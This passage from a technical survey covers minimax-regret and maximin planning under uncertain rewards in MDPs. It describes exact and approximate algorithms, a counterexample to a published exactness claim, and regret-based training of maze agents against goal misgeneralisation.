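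For problems like those in the table, listing the corners of R looks much better. The exact method for a finite list of reward functions then has to solve at most 256 ordinary MDPs with 64 states each and one LP, which should take seconds or minutes instead of 22 hours. The published experiments don't include this comparison. One argument for listing the nondominated policies instead is that a planner can build the list once and reuse it as a user's answers shrink R, since no new policy can become nondominated, whereas the corners change with every answer. But with 256 corners, solving the problem again after each answer takes little computation.

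When every state-action pair has its own unknown reward, the list of policies is shorter than the list of corners. An MDP with 7 states and 5 actions then has 35 unknowns and 2³⁵ corners, about 34 billion, but only 5⁷ = 78,125 deterministic policies. Constraint generation over the list of policies beat the MIP on this kind of problem. Both lists become too long to use when there are many states and many unknown rewards, and the MIP method is the only one of these exact algorithms that doesn't need a list.

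### What faster solvers might change

All these timings are more than a decade old. Regan and Boutilier used versions of CPLEX 11, and Oh and Kim used CPLEX 12.1 with a program written in Java. These timings are a poor guide to the largest problem a planner could solve exactly today, but a faster solver may not allow much larger problems. If each extra state tripled the MIP's running time, for example, a solver 1,000 times faster would handle only about six more states in the same time. Tighter big-M bounds could help more, because they let the solver drop branches earlier.

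More processors could speed up the list-based methods. The small LPs that test each policy on the list are independent of one another, as are the LPs that geometric traversal solves for the different borders of a region, so they can run in parallel. This would shorten each round, but the number of nondominated policies would stay the same.

*Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* later presented sampling-based algorithms that handle uncertain transitions as well as uncertain rewards.

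## Approximate methods and what they still guarantee

The exact methods timed so far can handle about ten states when every reward is uncertain, so larger problems need approximation. An approximate method returns a policy and usually an estimate of its max regret. The estimate guarantees a limit on how far the policy can fall short only if the true max regret cannot be higher. An estimate that may be too low can still help a planner choose between policies.

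### Planning for the central reward function

The simplest approximation plans for a single reward function in the middle of R. Suppose R is symmetric about a point c, so that for every r in R the mirror image 2c − r is also in R. For example, if R is defined by independent intervals, it is symmetric about their midpoints. An ordinary MDP solver can find an optimal policy for c, and the max regret of this policy is at most twice the minimax regret.

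To prove this, let (r, g) be the worst witness against f_c, so that its max regret is r·(g − f_c), and let f be any other policy. Under r, the regret of f is at least r·(g − f). Under the mirror image, it is at least (2c − r)·(f_c − f). The two add up to

r·(g − f_c) + 2c·(f_c − f).

The last term is never negative, because f_c is optimal for c. The two regrets of f therefore add up to at least the max regret of f_c, so the larger of them is at least half that max regret. Adam Kasperski and Paweł Zieliński proved the corresponding result in 2006 for combinatorial problems in which every cost has its own interval.

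In the safe/risky problem the midpoint is x = 5, so the central policy takes the risky action. Its max regret is 1, and the minimax regret is 0.9. The central policy's max regret can also be exactly twice the minimax regret. If x lies between 0 and 2, the midpoint is 1 and both actions are optimal there. Either one has a max regret of 1, while tossing a coin to choose between them has a max regret of 0.5.

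Many polytopes have no centre of symmetry, but the same calculation gives a weaker bound for them. Suppose that for some s ≥ 1, the point c − (r − c)/s is in R for every r in R. Weighting the regret under this point by s shows that the max regret of f_c is at most (1 + s) times the minimax regret. By a theorem of Minkowski, there is always a c for which s is at most the number of dimensions of R. Finding the best c takes one LP for each inequality that defines R, plus one more. For example, the set of three non-negative weights that sum to 1 is a triangle, for which the smallest s is 2 and the factor is 3.

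These bounds compare the policy with the best one but do not give its max regret, which remains hard to compute. A crude upper bound on max regret is the best value that any policy achieves under any candidate reward function, minus the policy's worst-case value. When the rewards lie in independent intervals, computing this bound requires solving one ordinary MDP with every reward at the top of its interval and evaluating the policy once with every reward at the bottom. For the risky action, the bound is 10 − 0 = 10, ten times the true max regret. The first term is the same for all policies, so the maximin policy minimises this bound.

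### Incomplete searches for a witness

Constraint generation spends nearly all its time searching for the reward function and competing policy that give the current policy the most regret. Any candidate reward function, together with its best policy, gives a lower bound on the current policy's max regret. A planner can therefore use a faster search that finds a pair with high regret, but not always the highest.

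Regan and Boutilier describe two such searches. Alternating optimisation repeats two steps: it fixes a reward function and finds the best rival policy with an MDP solver, then fixes that rival and uses an LP to find the reward function that most favours it over the agent's policy. The regret never falls from one step to the next, but the search can stop at a local maximum. In the safe/risky problem, for example, a search against the coin-toss policy that starts at x = 0.5 finds a regret of 0.5 instead of the maximum, 4.5. Regan and Boutilier give no measurements for this method and report that a simpler one does as well in practice.

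The simpler search solves only the LP relaxation of the MIP, in which the binary variables may be fractions. The solution includes a reward function from R, and an ordinary MDP solver finds the best policy for it. This reward function can be a poor choice, because a rival described by fractional variables can have a value that no real policy achieves. Against the coin-toss policy, the LP returns x = 0, where the fractional rival has value 100/19, about 5.3, but the best real policy has value 1. The regret at x = 0 is again 0.5.

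The optimal value of that LP, by contrast, is never below the true max regret. Here it is 4.76, and the true max regret is 4.5. Regan and Boutilier use only the reward function from the LP, since the LP's value may include part of the big-M constants. A planner that needs a guarantee could also use the LP value, or solve the exact MIP once for the final policy. The LP bound may often be too high to be useful, because the big-M constants grow with the planning horizon.

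In tests on random MDPs with up to 10 states, averaged over 100 runs, the minimax regret computed with the relaxed search was off by well under 10%, and the error did not grow with the number of states. Measuring this error requires the exact answer, so the tests cover only problems that the exact method can solve. Constraint generation may also fail to converge with the relaxed search, but the value of its master problem is still a valid lower bound on the minimax regret.

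With the relaxed search, each minimax-regret computation on the 90-state server-allocation problem took under 3 seconds. After 200 questions to a simulated user, the computed max regret was almost zero. This could have been an underestimate, but the loss under the user's actual rewards, which the experimenters knew, had also fallen almost to zero.

### Partial lists of policies

The list-based methods restrict the adversary to nondominated policies, and there may be thousands of these. If the list is incomplete, the adversary has fewer rivals to choose from and the computed regret may be too low. In this case, though, the planner can bound the error. Let ε be the largest amount, over all r in R, by which the best listed policy falls short of V*(r). If a policy f has max regret δ against the listed rivals, then for every r

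V*(r) − r·f ≤ (best listed value under r) + ε − r·f ≤ δ + ε.

So the true max regret of f is at most δ + ε. If f minimises δ, then δ is at most the minimax regret, so the max regret of f is within ε of the minimax regret. Regan and Boutilier bound this last gap by 2ε, which is correct but looser than necessary.

In the safe/risky problem, suppose the list contains only the risky action. The largest shortfall from the best value is 1, at x = 0, so ε = 1. The agent also takes the risky action, which has no regret against itself, so δ = 0. The bound δ + ε = 1 equals the true max regret.

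The Regan and Boutilier algorithm that works from the corners of the policies' regions computes ε as it builds the list. On random MDPs, ε fell to well under 1% of its starting value after 500 policies and close to 0.1% after 2,000.

The algorithm also revises the list while a user answers questions. Each answer shrinks R, so some listed policies are no longer optimal for any reward function left in R, and removing them makes room for others. The algorithm stores the reward function for which it found each policy. If that function is still in R, the policy stays. Otherwise, the algorithm solves a small LP to check whether the policy is still optimal for some reward function in R.

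The test problem was a simulated system that guides a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. At each point the system waits, gives a prompt that can be more or less intrusive, or calls a caregiver. The model has 3,012 state-action pairs and 12 unknown rewards. Regan and Boutilier kept the list short enough to compute a minimax-regret policy in at most one second, so it held less than 5% of the nondominated policies. The algorithm had ten seconds per question to revise the list.

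With revision, the upper bound δ + ε fell to 20% of its initial value after about 12 questions and to zero after about 60. With a fixed list, the bound took almost 35 questions to reach 20% and stalled at around 18%, presumably because policies missing from the list accounted for most of the remaining bound. An upper bound of zero proves that the policy is optimal for the user, which a lower bound cannot do.

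### Sampled models and surrogate objectives

When transitions are also uncertain, *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* and a longer article by Ahmed and colleagues draw a finite sample of complete models, each with its own transitions and rewards, and look for the policy with the lowest max regret over the sample. A policy's exact max regret over the sample never exceeds its true max regret, because the sample contains only some of the possible models, but it can be far lower. For example, if the worst case requires 20 independent rewards all to lie in the unfavourable half of their intervals, a uniformly random model meets this condition about once in a million draws.

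One way to get more out of a small sample is to draw many models and keep those whose optimal policies differ most. On 4 × 4 grids, a policy computed from 15 models picked this way had a max regret less than 10% higher on a test set of 250 models than on the 15. The 15 came from the same 250, so the test does not measure how well the 250 cover the other possible models.

The sampled problem is still hard, because a policy's value multiplies an action's probability π by the value v of taking that action, and both are unknown. For deterministic policies, binary variables handle the product exactly. For randomised ones, the method uses the identity

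πv = ((v + π)/2)² − ((v − π)/2)²

and replaces each square with a function made of straight pieces. Ahmed and colleagues bound the resulting error, but with few pieces the bound is loose. With four actions, values between 0 and 10 and five pieces, it allows an error of about 6 at each step.

Some approximate methods minimise a surrogate, a quantity that is easier to optimise than regret, in the hope that it leads to a similar policy. One surrogate adds up, over time, the difference between the best immediate reward available in each state and the immediate reward of the chosen action. If the uncertainty is independent across states, a dynamic program, which works backwards from the last step, minimises this sum by solving one small linear program per state and step.

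The surrogate can be higher or lower than the true regret. The 2013 paper includes a proposition that it is never higher, but the 2017 article states that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while another gives nothing now and 10 at the next step. The second action is optimal and has no regret, but its surrogate regret is 1. The 2017 article gives an example where the surrogate is too low. An agent starts in the first of three cells, and only the last cell gives a reward. Staying put forgoes no immediate reward, so its surrogate regret is 0, although moving to the last cell would have yielded up to 2.

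The other surrogate leads to a local search that changes the policy one time step at a time. When only one step changes, the occupancy measure before it and the values after it stay fixed, so an LP can find the action probabilities at that step that minimize the max regret over the sample. The search repeatedly sweeps backwards through the steps until no single-step change lowers the regret.

Ahmed and colleagues compared these methods on a grid with uncertain obstacles and rewards and on a stock-ordering problem with uncertain demand. They computed each policy from 15 models and tested it on 250. These are the results for the largest problem of each kind:

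| Problem | Method | Time | Max regret on 250 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 100 states | Direct MIP, randomised policies | 3,605 s | 1.428 |
| | Surrogate, by MIP | 3,610 s | 1.436 |
| | Single-step changes | 328 s | 1.413 |
| Stock, capacity 30 | Direct MIP, randomised policies | 3,601 s | 2.010 |
| | Surrogate, by dynamic program | 24 s | 1.868 |
| | Single-step changes | 124 s | 1.756 |

For MIPs that hit the one-hour limit, the rows show the best policy found by then. The direct MIP finished in 46 seconds on the smallest grid, which has 9 states, but its regret was still higher than the single-step search's (1.847 against 1.751). The piecewise-linear approximation or the small sample may explain the gap.

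### Regret as a sum of gaps

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, start from an exact formula for regret in a known model. Stated with rewards instead of their costs, the gap of an action is what the agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

gap(s,a) = V*(s) − r(s,a) − γ · Σ P(s,a,s′)V*(s′).

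A policy's regret is the sum of its gaps, weighted by how often it takes each action in each state. Unlike the surrogate above, each gap accounts for future rewards.

For a list of possible models, the algorithm first computes V* in each of them. It then repeats the following update for every state until the numbers settle:

reg(s) = min over a of max over models q of [ gap in q + γ · Σ P_q(s,a,s′) reg(s′) ].

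This is the usual maximin recursion with gaps in place of rewards. The adversary may switch models at every step or keep the same one throughout, so for a given policy the result is never below the max regret over the listed models. If the list is only a sample, leaving models out can lower the result and switching can raise it, so it could be above or below the true max regret.

Rigter and colleagues tighten the bound by letting the adversary switch only every n steps. In each state the agent then picks an option, here a small policy for the next n steps. Multiplying n by a whole number never raises the best achievable bound. The computation required rises quickly with n, because finding an option means solving a MIP that grows with the number of states reachable in n steps.

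Rigter and colleagues tested their method on treatment choice, grid navigation and an underwater glider in the Norwegian Sea with 12 hourly forecasts of the currents. It generally had a lower max regret than the alternatives, except for a MIP that finds the best deterministic policy over the listed models. The MIP could not solve the medical problems within 600 seconds. With larger n, the options beat the MIP because they can depend on the time step. The first surrogate did poorly with n = 1. The reported scores divide each max regret by the worst result on the same problem, so they rank the methods but don't show how large the regrets are.

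### Is the recursion exact?

Rigter and colleagues also claim that the recursion finds the exact minimax regret when the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning independent across state-action pairs. This appears to contradict the hardness results of Engelen and colleagues for the same condition. In both papers, the adversary picks one model for the whole run, and regret is the shortfall from the best policy for that model. Rigter and colleagues allow uncertain costs and end runs at a goal, while Engelen and colleagues fix the rewards and discount them. These differences don't explain the conflict, because discounting has the same effect as a fixed chance of ending at each step.

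A small example, not from either paper, shows that the claim is wrong. At the start, an agent can take offer A for a reward of x, or move on. It can then take either offer B for a reward of y, or a guaranteed reward of 1. The values x and y are independent, and each is either 0 or 10. There is no discounting.

| Policy | Regret by the recursion | True max regret |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | 10 | 10 |
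| Move on, take B | 10 | 10 |
| Move on, take the certain 1 | 18 | 9 |

The 18 comes from two gaps of 9. Moving on has a gap of 9 if x = 10 and y = 0, because A would have given 10 and the best remaining choice gives 1. Taking the certain 1 has a gap of 9 if y = 10. The recursion adds the two gaps, although y cannot be both 0 and 10. It therefore returns one of the first two policies, which have a max regret of 10, while the best deterministic policy has a max regret of 9. Tossing a coin between A and B reduces the max regret to 5, the lowest possible.

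The proof of the claim uses the premise that, under independence, any mixture of models that the adversary applies step by step is one of the possible models. This is true of the rewards and transitions in the example. But the gaps measure the agent against V*, which depends on the whole model, and the recursion takes V* from a different model at each step.

So the two papers do not conflict. The recursion solves an easier problem, and its answer is an upper bound on the minimax regret. Even an exact recursion of this kind would not run in polynomial time on a short description of the uncertainty. For example, 50 independent pairs with two possibilities each give 2⁵⁰ models, and the algorithm solves an MDP for each. In the example, options with n = 2 remove the error because the process ends after two steps.

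The next table applies the methods to the coin-toss policy in the safe/risky problem, whose true max regret is 4.5.

| Method | Figure | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating search from x = 0.5 | 0.5 | Too low |
| Relaxed MIP, regret under its reward function | 0.5 | Too low |
| Three sampled models, x = 2, 5 and 8 | 3.5 | Too low |
| Relaxed MIP, value of the LP | 4.76 | Too high |
| Recursion over x = 0 and x = 10 | 5 | Too high |
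| List with only the risky action, plus ε | 5.5 | Too high |
| Best possible value minus worst-case value | 9.5 | Too high |

### Small sets of policies

An agent that can learn something about the true model after deployment can prepare several policies and choose among them later. When only the rewards are uncertain, the max regret of such a set equals the ε from the partial lists, so Regan and Boutilier's algorithm also builds these sets and bounds their regret. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* considers small sets for a finite list of MDPs.

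Engelen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an actuator that slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. The agent picks a calibration c from 0, 1/8, …, 1 and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single calibration, 1/2, has a max regret of 1/4. The max regret falls to 1/16 with the set {0, 1/2, 1} and to 1/64 with {0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1}.

For larger problems they use a heuristic. Their benchmarks have two uncertain parameters, and they divide the range of each into 10 parts, giving 100 cells. They compute an optimal policy for the midpoint of each cell and estimate its regret in every cell. They then group policies with similar regret profiles and keep the one nearest the centre of each group. The benchmarks are a drone flying through a grid in uncertain wind, with values up to 100, and the climate control of a data centre, with values up to 2,080. The table shows the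 highest regret found over 1,000 random parameter values, averaged over three repetitions.

| Benchmark | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | 5 policies | 10 policies | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 98 states | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 44 s |
| Drone, 358 states | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 384 s |
| Drone, 1,813 states | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 2,358 s |
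| Data centre, 330 states | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 0.80 | 2,733 s |

Engelen and colleagues note that these figures underestimate the true regret because they come from finitely many samples. They compare the figures with the regret of the best single candidate policy, which they put at 0.039, 0.118, 0.146 and 41.5 on the four benchmarks. On the three larger benchmarks, every set has a lower figure, including sets of one. The two sets of figures use different measures, since a set of one is itself a single candidate and could not beat the best candidate on the same measure. The reference figures are estimated from the cells, by comparing the best value at a cell's midpoint with the policy's worst value anywhere in the cell. On the data centre, the two measures differ by a factor of almost three or more for the same policy, so the comparison is weak evidence for the benefit of using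 a set. The fall in the table from one policy to two is better evidence, because both columns use the same measure.

The cells could also provide an upper bound if a planner replaced each cell's midpoint value with a number that the best value cannot exceed anywhere in the cell. The planner could compute this number in polynomial time by treating the uncertain probabilities of different state-action pairs as independent and setting them all to their most favourable values. The obstacle is the number of cells, since dividing each of 10 parameters into 10 parts would create 10 billion.

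The regret of a set also assumes that the agent ends up using the best member. To test this, Engelen and colleagues fixed the parameters at 90 random settings of the data centre and let a standard trial-and-error algorithm choose among the policies, observing one run of 100 steps at a time. With 10 policies, it identified the best one in about half the cases after 10,000 runs, and the policy it recommended was almost as good as the best. The regret of the set does not include what the agent loses during these 10,000 runs, which amount to a million steps.

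## Experiments with trained agents that pursue the two objectives

The methods so far need a model small enough for a solver. A 13 × 13 maze in which any cell may contain a wall has more than 10⁵⁰ layouts, too many to include in an LP or MIP. For problems of this size, a neural network represents the policy, and maximin and minimax regret become training objectives.

The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. Each setting of the parameters is a level. A program called the adversary proposes levels, and the agent trains on them by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights of the agent's network to increase the return (the discounted sum of rewards). The objective is minimax regret if the adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and maximin if it searches for levels where the agent's return is low.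 The loop resembles constraint generation, with proposed levels as the witnesses and training in place of the master problem, but both the search for levels and the training are inexact.

### The 2020 version with a second agent

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced the regret version, a method called PAIRED, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They cite Regan and Boutilier's work and note that its solution methods do not scale to deep learning.

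Regret depends on the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. PAIRED therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels as the main agent, the protagonist. In each round the adversary builds a level and both agents attempt it several times. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

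An unsolvable level scores 0, because both agents fail. Among levels that only the antagonist solves, easier ones score higher if faster solutions earn more reward. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.999, a goal 10 steps away is worth 0.991 and one 100 steps away is worth 0.906. The adversary should therefore begin with easy levels and move to harder ones as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level if one exists and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns among successes and among failures. In a maze with a reward of 1, γ = 0.999 and a limit of 128 steps, successes return between 0.88 and 1 and failures return 0. Failing on a solvable level therefore gives a regret of at least 0.88, while a policy that always succeeds has a regret of at most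 0.12.

The test mazes were hand-designed and not part of the training. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for maximin training and 0% for training on random levels. On another maze the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from only five training runs with ten trials each. The maximin adversary tended to build mazes with unreachable goals. In a simulation of a hopping robot, it drove the agent's return to zero once the experimenters lifted the limit on the adversary's strength.

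### The theory of goal misgeneralisation

An agent can keep its skills in a new situation and use them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, a proxy goal, instead of to the cheese.

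They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some such policy falls short of the best true return by more than a constant C.

Their first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on the distinguishing ones, so its average is at most α below the best. If α ≤ ε and training only gets within ε of the best average, it could produce this policy. If a share β of the levels are distinguishing after deployment, the policy loses more than βC. For example, with α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.8, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.8 afterwards. The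 theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

By the second theorem, any policy whose max regret is within ε of the lowest possible also has a return within ε of the best on any mix of levels. The proof uses the assumption that the policy sees the whole level, so one policy can be optimal on every level at once. The minimax regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every level. The converse also holds, because a policy within ε of the best for every mix must have a max regret of at most ε. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within η of the highest, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

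This is an easier form of minimax regret than the one for a reward polytope, where the agent has to hedge between reward functions it can't tell apart. The agent has to hedge here too if it can't see which level it is in. The guarantee then weakens by the difference between the minimax regret and the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve on the deployment mix. In the safe/risky problem, the minimax regret is 0.9. If x is always 10 after deployment, another policy would have no regret, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of 0.9. The minimax-regret policy has exactly this shortfall, earning 9.1 instead of 10.

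Both theorems use the same ε, but a regret of at most ε on every level is a much stronger requirement than an average within ε of the best. Most of the difficulty with the second theorem is in satisfying its premise, and only experiments can show whether training comes close to doing so.

### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on a 13 × 13 grid:

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
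|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate. For example, a level with unreachable cheese is always non-distinguishing. The share of distinguishing levels in the training mix ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and extra runs used either no distinguishing levels or only distinguishing levels. The tests used only distinguishing levels.

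They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomisation trains on levels drawn at random from the mix.
- Robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥) draws levels from the same mix, keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer of 4,096, and trains only on the buffer.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to levels in the buffer, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, and keeps an edited level if its estimated regret is high. In the main experiments the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

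The regret estimate was the best return on a level minus the current agent's average return there. One version, "max-latest", used the highest return seen on that level during training. The other, "oracle-latest", computed the true best return with a shortest-path algorithm, which in the keys-and-chests environment meant checking 21,600 orders of collection. Such an oracle is rarely available outside small mazes like these.

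Agents trained with domain randomisation misgeneralised until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and keys environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. These agents did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned a high proxy return on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner environment when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. PLR⊥ with the max-latest estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

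The regret-based methods had more simulated experience. Every method updated the network on the same number of steps (200 million, or 400 million for keys and chests), but the settings imply that finding and scoring levels roughly tripled the total for PLR⊥ and ACCEL. In the dish environment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran domain randomisation for 1,500 million steps. Domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising when 1 level in 1,000 was distinguishing. When distinguishing levels were rarer, it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps, so extra experience does not explain the whole difference there.

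The dish result also depends on how the agent's observations encode the maze. The main experiments encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, to make the proxy goal easier to learn. When the dish's position was encoded only once, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were rare.

### Where regret-based training still failed

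The theorem assumes an adversary that can choose any level, but a real adversary can use only the levels it finds. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, PLR⊥ never sampled one and the restricted edits of ACCEL could not create one, so the agents trained with both methods misgeneralised. Even with this mix, ACCEL succeeded when its edits could place the cheese anywhere.

Poor regret estimates caused a different failure in the keys-and-chests environment, where ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high return by chance. Suppose the best possible return is 2.8, the highest seen so far is 1 and the current average is 0.9. The estimated regret is then 0.1 but the true regret is 1.9, so the adversary would pass over a level it should choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest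 that ACCEL's greater freedom worsened the failure by letting the adversary follow the biased estimates further.

They also tested individual agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents trained on regret failed to reach the cheese when it was in particular positions.

### Maximin training

In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximin allows goal misgeneralisation when some levels have a low best achievable return. Let v be the best achievable return on the level where that return is lowest. No policy can guarantee more than v, so a policy that earns exactly v on every level is maximin, even if it could earn far more on other levels. If one level is unsolvable, v is 0 and every policy is maximin, including the one that always goes to the corner. The same problem arises when a candidate reward function is 0 everywhere.

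Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents on the maximin objective in the corner and keys environments. They used PLR⊥ and two versions of ACCEL, replacing the regret estimate with the negative of the agent's average return. None of these methods produced capable agents, even on non-distinguishing levels. In the corner environment, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the buffer for most training mixes, falling to about 50% as distinguishing levels became more common. Only 7% to 18% of the levels from the random generators were unsolvable. The researchers think the agents failed mainly because they never received a reward on the levels they trained on, and so had nothing to learn from.

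The runs are therefore weak evidence about maximin in general. The maximin runs did not exclude unsolvable levels. In the corner environment, every solvable level has a best return of at least 0.88. If the adversary could use only solvable levels, a maximin policy would have to reach the cheese in at least 88% of attempts on every level, so it could not always go to the corner. Training might fail even with this restriction, because the adversary would still favour levels where the agent earns nothing.

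### Errors in regret estimates

Most training methods have neither an oracle nor an antagonist. As *TRACED* (2025) explains, the optimal policy is unknown in complex environments, so these methods use proxy scores. The two most common scores use the agent's value function, a learned prediction of its future return:

- Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which an attempt goes better than predicted, and counts worse-than-predicted steps as 0.
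- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return so far on the level and subtracts the predicted return.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes PVL as significantly biased because its targets depend on the current policy, which may be far from optimal. MaxMC removes some of this bias, but both scores can misestimate regret.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the MaxMC and PVL scores on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly by how often a trained agent succeeded. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate p. If only success earns a reward, the regret on a solvable level is roughly 1 − p, so the score should fall as p rises. PVL correlated weakly with p(1 − p), which is highest for levels the agent solves half the time, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered also scored high. This test covers one agent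 in one environment. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicted its returns badly because it saw only part of its surroundings. They also found that true regret worked well as a score where they could compute it.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze where the agent must find a key to open a door. On hard levels like this, the agent tends to do worse than predicted, which PVL ignores, and MaxMC needs at least one successful attempt. The paper proposes an alternative for deterministic environments, where the agent could repeat its actions up to any point and then continue with its current policy. The best achievable return is therefore at least the discounted rewards up to that point plus the discounted value of the state it reached. If the value at the start is 0.2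 and the agent reaches a state worth 0.9 after discounting, its regret is at least 0.7, even if the attempt then fails.

This bound holds for the true value function, but a learned value function can be too high, and then even an unsolvable level can get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved, which also discards solvable levels that are still too hard for it. They report that their score improved every method they tried it with.

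Other recent methods do not estimate regret. Rutherford and colleagues choose levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. *PACE* (2026) chooses them by how much training on a level changes the policy's parameters, partly because errors in the value function distort the usual scores. These methods may train better agents, but they are not designed to minimize maximum regret. For example, p(1 − p) is 0 on a solvable level where the agent always fails, even though regret is at its highest there.

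### Whether training reaches the optimum

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own behaviour, and if the adversary and antagonist are also jointly doing the best they can against the protagonist. They do not prove that training meets these conditions. *SPADE* (2026) trains a reasoning agent against an environment designer that earns more when the agent's regret is higher. It similarly proves that the agent has no regret in any environment at a pure Nash equilibrium (where no player randomises between strategies), under assumptions which imply that a single policy can be optimal everywhere.

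Max regret is convex in the occupancy measure but generally not in the weights of a neural network, so training can stop at a poor local minimum. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) note in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training is known to be unstable when the adversary is also a neural network.

They prove convergence for a simpler adversary that only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of N levels. It maximises the agent's expected regret plus a bonus, weighted by τ, for spreading the probabilities evenly. The agent then minimises a smoothed version of max regret, which exceeds the true maximum over the list by at most τ·ln N. With 4,000 levels and τ = 0.01, the excess is at most 0.083.

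The proof requires the adversary to learn faster than the agent. It guarantees that at some point in training the slope of the smoothed max regret with respect to the weights is smaller than a chosen tolerance, but the policy at that point could still be far from the best one. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound on the number of steps by up to 16. In their experiments, Monette and colleagues mostly replaced the fixed list of levels with one to which new levels were added, and they used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that the proof does not cover. Training on exact regret gave by far the best results on the worst levels of a small maze task. On a harder benchmark, their method beat earlier ones only when it used p(1 − p) as the score.

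### What these experiments leave untested

In these experiments, the environment the agent will face is uncertain, but the reward function is known. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal for the true goal even on rare distinguishing levels, and note that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those cases. An agent with a reward polytope lacks such a signal, so the results do not show how regret-based training would handle uncertainty about what to value.

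None of the training runs certifies its agent's max regret either. The highest regret on the tested levels is only a lower bound on max regret, even if an oracle supplies the best return for each level. Even in small MDPs with uncertain rewards, there is generally no short proof that a policy's max regret is low. Rutherford and colleagues propose a stricter test than the usual handful of hand-designed mazes. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels, find the small percentage on which the agent does worst, and run it on those levels again. This measures the agent's success on its worst random levels, such as the worst 1%, but would probably miss a failure that occurs on one level in a million.

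## Should ease of computation decide which rule a cautious agent uses

Nobody seems to have published a direct argument about whether a planner with uncertain rewards should choose maximin because it is a linear program and minimax regret is not. The literature contains remarks about related rules, a few experiments, and examples of which rules researchers have chosen. Arguments below that cite no source are inferences from the mathematics.

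### Published arguments from tractability

The closest argument comes from Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*. They consider planners who can sample from a probability distribution over possible MDPs, such as doctors whose patients differ in sensitivity to insulin. A common rule for such planners is the percentile criterion, which picks the policy with the highest value reached with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Finding that policy is NP-hard in general. Earlier researchers avoided this by assuming a convenient distribution, while Chen and Bowling allow any distribution and change the objective.

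"Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization" ranks the possible MDPs from the policy's worst outcome to its best and describes an objective as a set of weights on the ranks. Equal weights give the expected value, all the weight on the worst outcome gives the worst case, and all the weight on one rank gives the percentile criterion. The paper proves that if the weights never increase from worse outcomes to better ones (and meet a smoothness condition), a planner with uncertain rewards can find a near-optimal policy in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The percentile criterion doesn't meet these conditions because it ignores everything below its chosen rank. Conditional value at risk, the average over a worst share of outcomes such as the worst 10%, does meet them.

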